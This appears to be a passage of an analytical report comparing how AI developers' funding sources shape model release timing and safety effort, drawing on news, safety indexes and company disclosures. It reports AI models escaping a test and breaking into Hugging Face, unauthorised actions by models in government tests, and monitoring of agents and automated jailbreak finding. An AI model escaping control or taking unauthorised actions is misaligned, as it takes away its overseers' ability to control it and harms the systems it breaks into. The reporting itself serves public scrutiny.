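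In April 2026 Pichai said that the internal version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had perhaps set a higher standard because of its experience with search (PPC Land). The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) also reports his explanation that LaMDA had not been trained enough on human feedback. OpenAI had used that kind of training to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Google could have done more of this training sooner, so the technical fault may have lasted partly because none of its leaders were in a hurry to fix it.

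Internal documents shown at a trial in 2025 provide later evidence that Google worried about losing searches. According to MLex, they revealed concern that rival AI apps would reduce its share of the search market. But the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) states that chatbots "do not yet cannibalize Search". It reports that revenue from search and related products rose from over $175 billion in 2023 to over $198 billion in 2024, and that AI Overviews had increased American searches by 1.5% to 2%. The department had a reason to stress that AI had not yet weakened Google's search monopoly, since it wanted the court to act against that monopoly. Executives in 2021 could not have known these figures and may still have feared the loss.

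According to Mondaq, the court's 2024 ruling called generative AI perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. It is easier to show that competition had this effect than that Google planned to suppress LaMDA. Google had several reasons to delay releasing the model, and little reason to hurry until ChatGPT came out.

Microsoft also has other large businesses, but it moved faster than Google. Fortune (2023) explains that Microsoft sells workplace software, which a chatbot could improve, while Google depended on advertisements beside search results. Microsoft had little to lose in search because its share was small. It also knew how embarrassing a release could be, having withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. Whether an owner waits may depend less on having another business than on whether the new product threatens that business.

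### How long the companies that sell models waited

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought at the time that the delay achieved little because others could easily build a similar model, but that it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI had no paying customers for its models then, so it lost little revenue by waiting.

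OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. Its technical report says the company spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it worried that a launch would make other developers rush. Forecasters hired by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger, but the company launched the model in March anyway. Some members of the public had already been using GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing for five weeks without knowing it.

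In the months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI built ChatGPT around an older model in about two weeks. The New York Times reported that executives wanted to get ahead of rival chatbots. OpenAI therefore rushed out a weaker model while it was being careful with its strongest one, and ChatGPT's release set off the race.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In its Core Views on AI Safety, the company said it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. But it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by then and had no sales to protect, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a company that depends on sales would behave.

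| Model | Developer's main source of money at the time | Finished or first described | Open to outside users | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Donations | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Meena, later LaMDA | Owner's search advertising | January 2020 | March 2023, as Bard | 38 months |
| First Claude | Investors | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 10 to 12 months |
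| GPT-4 | Investors and early sales | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

Google waited longest, which fits the claim about owners. However, its 38 months cover a series of models, and the Meena of 2020 was much weaker than the LaMDA behind Bard. The last three waits also ended within a week of one another, with Claude and GPT-4 released on 14 March 2023 and Bard on 21 March, although an owner, investors and customers had paid for them in very different proportions. GPT-4 might have come out then anyway, but Google and Anthropic were both responding to what OpenAI had already released.

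OpenAI's testing periods then became shorter. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

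The reported fall in testing time looks larger than it was if readers compare GPT-4's whole seven-month wait before release with the few days that outside testers had with a later model. Later models were also often modest improvements on ones that OpenAI had already tested. But automating tests does little to help testers find a danger sooner if nobody has thought to test for it.

By then Google was in a similar hurry to release models, and its advertising income had not visibly made it more patient. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but published no safety documentation for about three weeks, although it had promised governments that it would report on important releases. Google said the first version was experimental and that documentation would follow at full release. OpenAI had done much the same in February, publishing the safety report for its deep research tool more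 than three weeks after launch.

### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos could find "tens of thousands" of software weaknesses that expert hackers would struggle to find, and could also write the code to exploit them. OpenAI was preparing a similar model to offer to only a small set of companies.

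OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to safety in August. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A source told Axios that the incident began a wider change in how the laboratories thought about safety, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. Anthropic said on 14 August that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI paused some of its work on models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

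By early September OpenAI was limiting access to Astra, while Anthropic was advertising new models with looser restrictions. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and cybersecurity work about 60% less often for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then close to publishing its share prospectus. The safeguards may have become more accurate rather than weaker, but customers would like fewer interruptions in either case.

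OpenAI held back, although it depended more on outside capital than Anthropic did. Its losses were far larger, so if a need for money always led to early release, OpenAI should have been in more of a hurry. It had just suffered the worse public incident, although in tests by the UK AI Security Institute most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from an OpenAI model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers. Researchers can leave, as customers can, so the risk of losing them may have given OpenAI a commercial reason for caution.

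*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who said in November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff at both were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

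### The cost of holding back, and how internal use repays it

Suppose a company sells $5 billion of access to its models each month, and loses another $250 million of monthly sales to rivals for every month it withholds a new model. A three-month delay costs it $250 million in the first month, $500 million in the second and $750 million in the third, or $1.5 billion in total. Afterwards, its sales remain $750 million a month lower until it wins the customers back. Investors may also lower their valuation of the company, which matters most if it needs to raise money soon.

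An owner such as Google can use other income to replace the sales it loses by delaying a release, so it can survive the delay. But it also loses users, who might take their searches to a rival.

How much revenue a developer loses by restricting a model depends heavily on what rivals offer. If nobody else offers anything as good, existing customers have no better model to switch to, and the company gives up only new sales. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Mythos. Axios reported in May that many people thought Anthropic had surged ahead because of Mythos, though most of them could not use it. A restricted model can therefore help sell the company's other models. Anthropic was also so short of compute that summer that it bought more at high short-term prices, so it might have struggled to offer a large model to everyone anyway.

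A company can also earn back the cost of a model by using it internally. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Code and data from one model help the company build the next, which it can sell. Not releasing the model also prevents rivals from training theirs on its answers.

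Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so it may not have sacrificed anything by keeping the model internal. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic kept developing models while others slowed down, it would probably reach AGI first. A late release is therefore poor evidence that a company is developing its models slowly.

A lack of releases is not good evidence of safety. Mills points out that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders also have less chance to find an unreleased model's faults.

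Mills describes a middle course in which companies keep their strongest models and sell products built with them, for example in science or business software. Such a company would earn money somewhat as High-Flyer does, by using its own technology rather than selling access to it. It would have less reason to release a model and more reason to develop it quickly.

### Why some companies give models away

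A company that publishes a model's weights usually gives up most of the income it could have earned by selling access. It may still gain if the free model increases demand for something else it sells. Economists call such products complements, like printers and ink.

A cloud company has the clearest reason to give a model away. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a task on a closed model that runs on a competitor's computers, so the cloud company earns nothing. If a free model can do the same task on $20 of chips rented from the cloud company, and $6 of that is profit, the company gains $6 by releasing the model. A company that depended on selling the $100 service would lose nearly all its income from that customer.

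Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo in December 2026. The model is free, but Amazon earns money if customers run it on chips rented from Amazon's cloud.

An advertising company benefits less directly from releasing its models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its income. Meta could use outside developers' improvements in its own apps and avoid depending on a competitor's model. Free models also put pressure on the prices OpenAI and Google could charge. But from Llama 2 onwards, the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept the models from Meta's largest competitors.

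A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. That December, Bloomberg reported that Meta might keep its next leading model closed and sell access to it. Meta still earned its money from advertising, so its source of funding cannot explain the change. The disappointing reception of Llama 4, the cost of its new data centres and DeepSeek's success with open models may all have made giving models away less attractive. Safety may also have mattered, though the danger of releasing weights existed before 2025.

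DeepSeek had no advertising or cloud business when it published R1, which is evidence against the idea that companies give models away only to sell something else. Liang has said that openness attracts talented people, which could help a laboratory that is short of money for salaries.

Companies also tend to publish models they don't expect to earn much from. Google keeps its main Gemini models closed but gives away Gemma, a family of smaller models based on the same research. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025 while continuing to sell stronger ones.

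In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models would benefit if governments scrutinized open ones more closely. The warnings could still be true, but a rule against open weights would do these two companies little harm and would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

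An owner can also give away access to a model without releasing its weights. Axios reported in 2025 that the investor Josh Wolfe had argued Google could use search profits to offer Gemini free or nearly free and draw users away from ChatGPT. OpenAI would find it harder to match that offer for long because it has to pay for its free users with money from subscribers, advertisers or investors.

### Separating funding from competition

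Google clearly waited longer than OpenAI to release its models during only one long period, which ended with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, competition has increased for everyone, and both companies have sped up their releases. Comparing Google before and after that date would provide little evidence of how an owner's business affects releases, because its owner's business was the same throughout. Comparing Google with OpenAI before that date is more useful, but it covers only one search company and one small laboratory.

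If funding had a large and lasting effect, some difference between the two groups should have lasted through the race, but it is hard to find one in the dates. In 2025, both Google and OpenAI published safety documents late. In the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because its development was delayed, not because Google was holding back a finished model. The most visible restrictions on models that year came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling models for their income, perhaps because their models were the most dangerous.

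Competition also limits what one company's restraint can achieve. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). A company with a rich owner would have faced the same problem. But the delays of 2026 came while competition was still intense, after models had broken into real systems, so a serious enough incident can evidently slow a release despite commercial pressure.

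## Measures of safety effort

Release dates reflect only part of a developer's effort on safety. Developers publish few figures on the other parts, such as compute, staff and outside testing, so comparisons between developers rely mostly on experts' grades.

### Compute for safety

The clearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and EconoTimes reported it in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

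Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to research and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of compute over the quarter. If all of the spending went to research, safety work used about $600 million, still far less than the $5.0 billion Anthropic paid for short-term compute.

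A share measured over one week can also change when safety work does not. If a company uses 6 of its 100 units of compute on safety and then starts a training run that takes another 50, the share falls to 4%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, includes Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure the total effort. Work such as planning tests or reading transcripts probably does need much less. But the argument also suits a company with a small share to report, and some safety researchers have wanted far more compute than they received.

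In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never came close to providing that much and that its leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it.

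This is the best single piece of evidence that a popular product can take resources from safety research. But Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so a dispute among the company's leaders may also have hurt the team.

OpenAI had promised the team a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share would have become small even if the company had kept the pledge. You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew that fast after July 2023, it was 27 times as large three years later, and a fifth of the original stock would be less than 1% of the new one.

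Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure, so nobody can say whether laboratories with rich owners give safety a larger share of their compute than Anthropic does.

A common standard would help, but developers would first have to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes treating doubtful cases as capabilities work, since companies would otherwise relabel capabilities research as safety work. The rule is for limiting the pace of AI development, not for measuring safety effort. If Anthropic's definition of safety work is more generous, its safety share would be below 6% under this rule.

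Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company log every computing job, including its chip-hours and the model and data it used. They think a company with a strong reason to cheat could defeat a simple version of this log, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the error could be as large as all the compute Anthropic reports using for safety.

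Outside inspectors may also be unable to publish everything they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Any laboratory racing against others has that motive, however it is funded.

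Anthropic has also published figures on how it monitors its own AI agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August, and its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. So few human reviews could mean that the automatic system sorts the transcripts well, or that Anthropic has too few reviewers.

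### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using company documents, press reports, test results and a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

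Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute lists as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. For example, a company gains credit for endorsing a statement, organised by the institute, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

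Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five that did (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but a company that keeps quiet about good work would also score badly. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice and can't check what companies report. Leaving out the whole information-sharing area, which includes the survey, would not change the order of the top four.

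Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models. It argued that businesses can add the safety controls they need. This objection is partly valid, because a grade for the original model does not cover controls that customers add. However, customers can also remove controls, and Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in a separate comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

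### Scores by source of funding

The table arranges the nine companies by their main source of money when the institute collected its evidence. "Current harms" covers privacy, military use, safety test results and the company's record of serious incidents. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Main source of money | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Published safety framework |
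|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owner's other business | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | Owner's other business | 1.32 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Owner's other business | 0.87 | C- | F | No |
| xAI | Owner's other business | 0.65 | F | F | Yes |
| Anthropic | Selling models and raising capital | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Selling models and raising capital | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
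| Z.ai | Selling models and raising capital | 0.88 | C- | F | No |
| Mistral | Selling models and raising capital | 0.33 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Trading fund | 0.47 | D- | F | No |

The four companies with owners average 1.21 and the four that sell models average 1.54, a difference of about 0.3. The range of scores within each group is at least four times as large, at 1.36 for the companies with owners and 2.33 for those that sell models.

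Which of the two averages is higher also depends on how one classifies xAI, which had relied mainly on outside investors until SpaceX bought it that February. If xAI counts as a company that sells models, that group's average falls to 1.36 and the average for companies with owners rises to 1.40.

The case that funding matters looks stronger among the five American companies, where Anthropic and OpenAI both scored higher than the three with owners. But five companies are too few to rule out chance, and Google DeepMind scored much closer to OpenAI than to xAI. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same, although Z.ai makes its money by selling models and Alibaba Cloud belongs to a large online retailer.

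DeepSeek's low score is weak evidence about companies funded by narrow applications, since it is the only one in the group. It did not answer the survey and had published no safety framework. It took its first outside money just after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition will let readers compare DeepSeek before and after the change.

xAI already allows a rough comparison of this kind. In the previous edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced in December, it came fourth of eight companies with a D. After SpaceX bought it, xAI came seventh of nine with an F. But it also failed to answer the survey this time, as it had not done since the first edition, and Musk controlled the company before and after the purchase.

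### Safety frameworks and promises to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. All five American companies in the index have one, and none of the other four does. So a company's country predicts whether it has a framework, but its source of funding does not.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models came close to specified dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors release dangerous models without similar safeguards. Google and Meta weakened their promises even though their other income should make it easiest for them to pause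 alone. The most likely reason is that all four companies feared falling behind their competitors.

The frameworks also leave most of the power with executives. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that the executives wanted. The reviewers criticised Meta's framework for giving its board no power over releases. A developer in either group could publish a detailed framework and still release a model that its safety staff opposed.

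Goals with deadlines are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automatic method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method had to defeat Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the people in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but outsiders can at least see the date and the standard.

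### Staff and resignations

The institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes. Anthropic says elsewhere that hundreds of its people work on safeguards, though many of them may not be researchers. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

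Resignations have revealed more about disagreements inside the companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote about repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

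These people knew the companies well, and at least some gave up valuable jobs to say what they thought. Their statements are good evidence that commercial and competitive pressure worries safety staff at both leading companies that sell models, but weak evidence that such companies do less for safety than others. A company with hundreds of safety staff will have more resignations over safety than one with hardly any, and people who joined because they worried about the dangers of AI are more likely to leave over them.

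Companies also differ in how freely staff can speak, so a lack of public criticism from researchers may mean that they are content or that they are afraid. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. They also cited OpenAI's alleged dismissal of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister, as a sign that its conduct did not match its policy.

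### Money, reputation and customers

Beyond some minimum, safety effort seems to depend more on how a company uses its money than on how much it has. Alphabet and Meta had money to spare, but both scored below OpenAI, which was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. Spare money better explains Anthropic's safety effort, since the company had a large reserve and, as Mowshowitz notes, positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Lack of money may still hold back the smaller companies. A team of ten costs little, but extensive testing and large safety experiments are expensive, and Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek had far less to spend than the leading American companies.

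Income from selling models can also pay for safety work outside the company. OpenAI told the institute that its Foundation had committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI's dangers as one of its main areas. The Foundation's wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI, so its ability to pay depends on the company's commercial success. OpenAI itself has a $2 million programme of grants for outside research on AI and mental health, which received more than 1,000 applications.

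AI developers funded from another business got slightly worse grades for current harms, on average, than companies that sell models. Google DeepMind got a C, Alibaba Cloud a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F. The grades therefore offer little evidence that owners avoid visible harm to protect their reputation in the other business. The reviewers cited a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. Meta's advertising revenue has kept growing quickly. Reputation protects the public only if an owner's other customers know about the harm, care about it and can go elsewhere. For example, a household that relies on Starlink for its internet connection is unlikely to cancel because of Grok.

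Google may be different, since it held back a chatbot before 2023 partly out of concern for its reputation. But that concern did not stop it from licensing Character's technology. The reviewers also cited lawsuits that connect Google with Character's chatbots and allege that the chatbots led users to self-harm and death.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead partly because they sell to businesses that want models to follow instructions and resist manipulation. Both did comparatively well on safety tests. Mistral also sells to businesses, but it got an F for current harms. It leaves much of the safety work to its customers, similar to how the travel agencies in Tsoy's analysis add their own safety training.

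Customer demand also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's best grades, a B for governance and a B+ for sharing information. Few people choose a coding assistant because of its maker's policy on whistleblowers. Anthropic may hope to impress governments, investors and the researchers it wants to hire, or its leaders may think these practices are right.

### Safety that customers want

If customers drive safety work, and Trout is right about which harms they care about, companies should do better on ordinary failures than on rare catastrophes. The letter grades of all nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety. The gap fits this prediction, but it could also arise because reviewers who fear catastrophe grade existential safety more strictly, or because nobody yet knows how to control an AI more intelligent than people.

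No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, when a model helps them. Almost none had an independent expert review its safety tests. OpenAI completed its outside tests only after many of its own staff had begun using the model, even though a model that tries to escape control could do so inside the company. Customers would gain little from any of these precautions in their everyday work.

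Some work can both improve the product and reduce catastrophic risk. A system that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files may also stop one that is trying to sabotage research. Safeguards against biological weapons, by contrast, sometimes annoy paying customers by interrupting legitimate medical questions. Anthropic's automatic jailbreak finder is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe than the company's results on general safety tests. Google DeepMind and Meta publish frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, so labs funded by another product do some such work too.

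### Law, public pressure and founders' aims

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that several American states now require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, and that Anthropic supported those laws. The laws may account for some of the newer safety frameworks. They apply to large developers however they are funded, so they probably make companies' published descriptions of their safety practices look more alike.

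The federal government has also imposed some of the restraint that companies might claim as voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the government asked it to, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Both companies sell models, so counting these delays as voluntary would overstate the safety effort of companies that fund their research this way.

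Public pressure falls mainly on companies with popular products. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and modelled their case on New Mexico's against Meta. Both companies serve huge numbers of young people, though OpenAI sells models and Meta sells advertising. Mistral and Z.ai face much less of this pressure in the United States.

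Some of what the index measures could also be advertising to investors. According to an analysis from Fudan University, observers have linked Anthropic's call for a pause to its share offering.

Companies with the same source of money can also take opposite political positions. Anthropic backed state safety laws, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the donors who gave more than $100 million to a political group that opposes AI regulation. The donation was Brockman's rather than OpenAI's, but he is one of the company's most powerful leaders.

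The founders' aims predict which laboratories rank highest at least as well as funding does. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all set out to build general AI while warning of its dangers, and their laboratories took the first three places although they were funded in two different ways. But a founder's concern does not guarantee a high grade. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and warned of AI's dangers for years, but his company xAI received an F.
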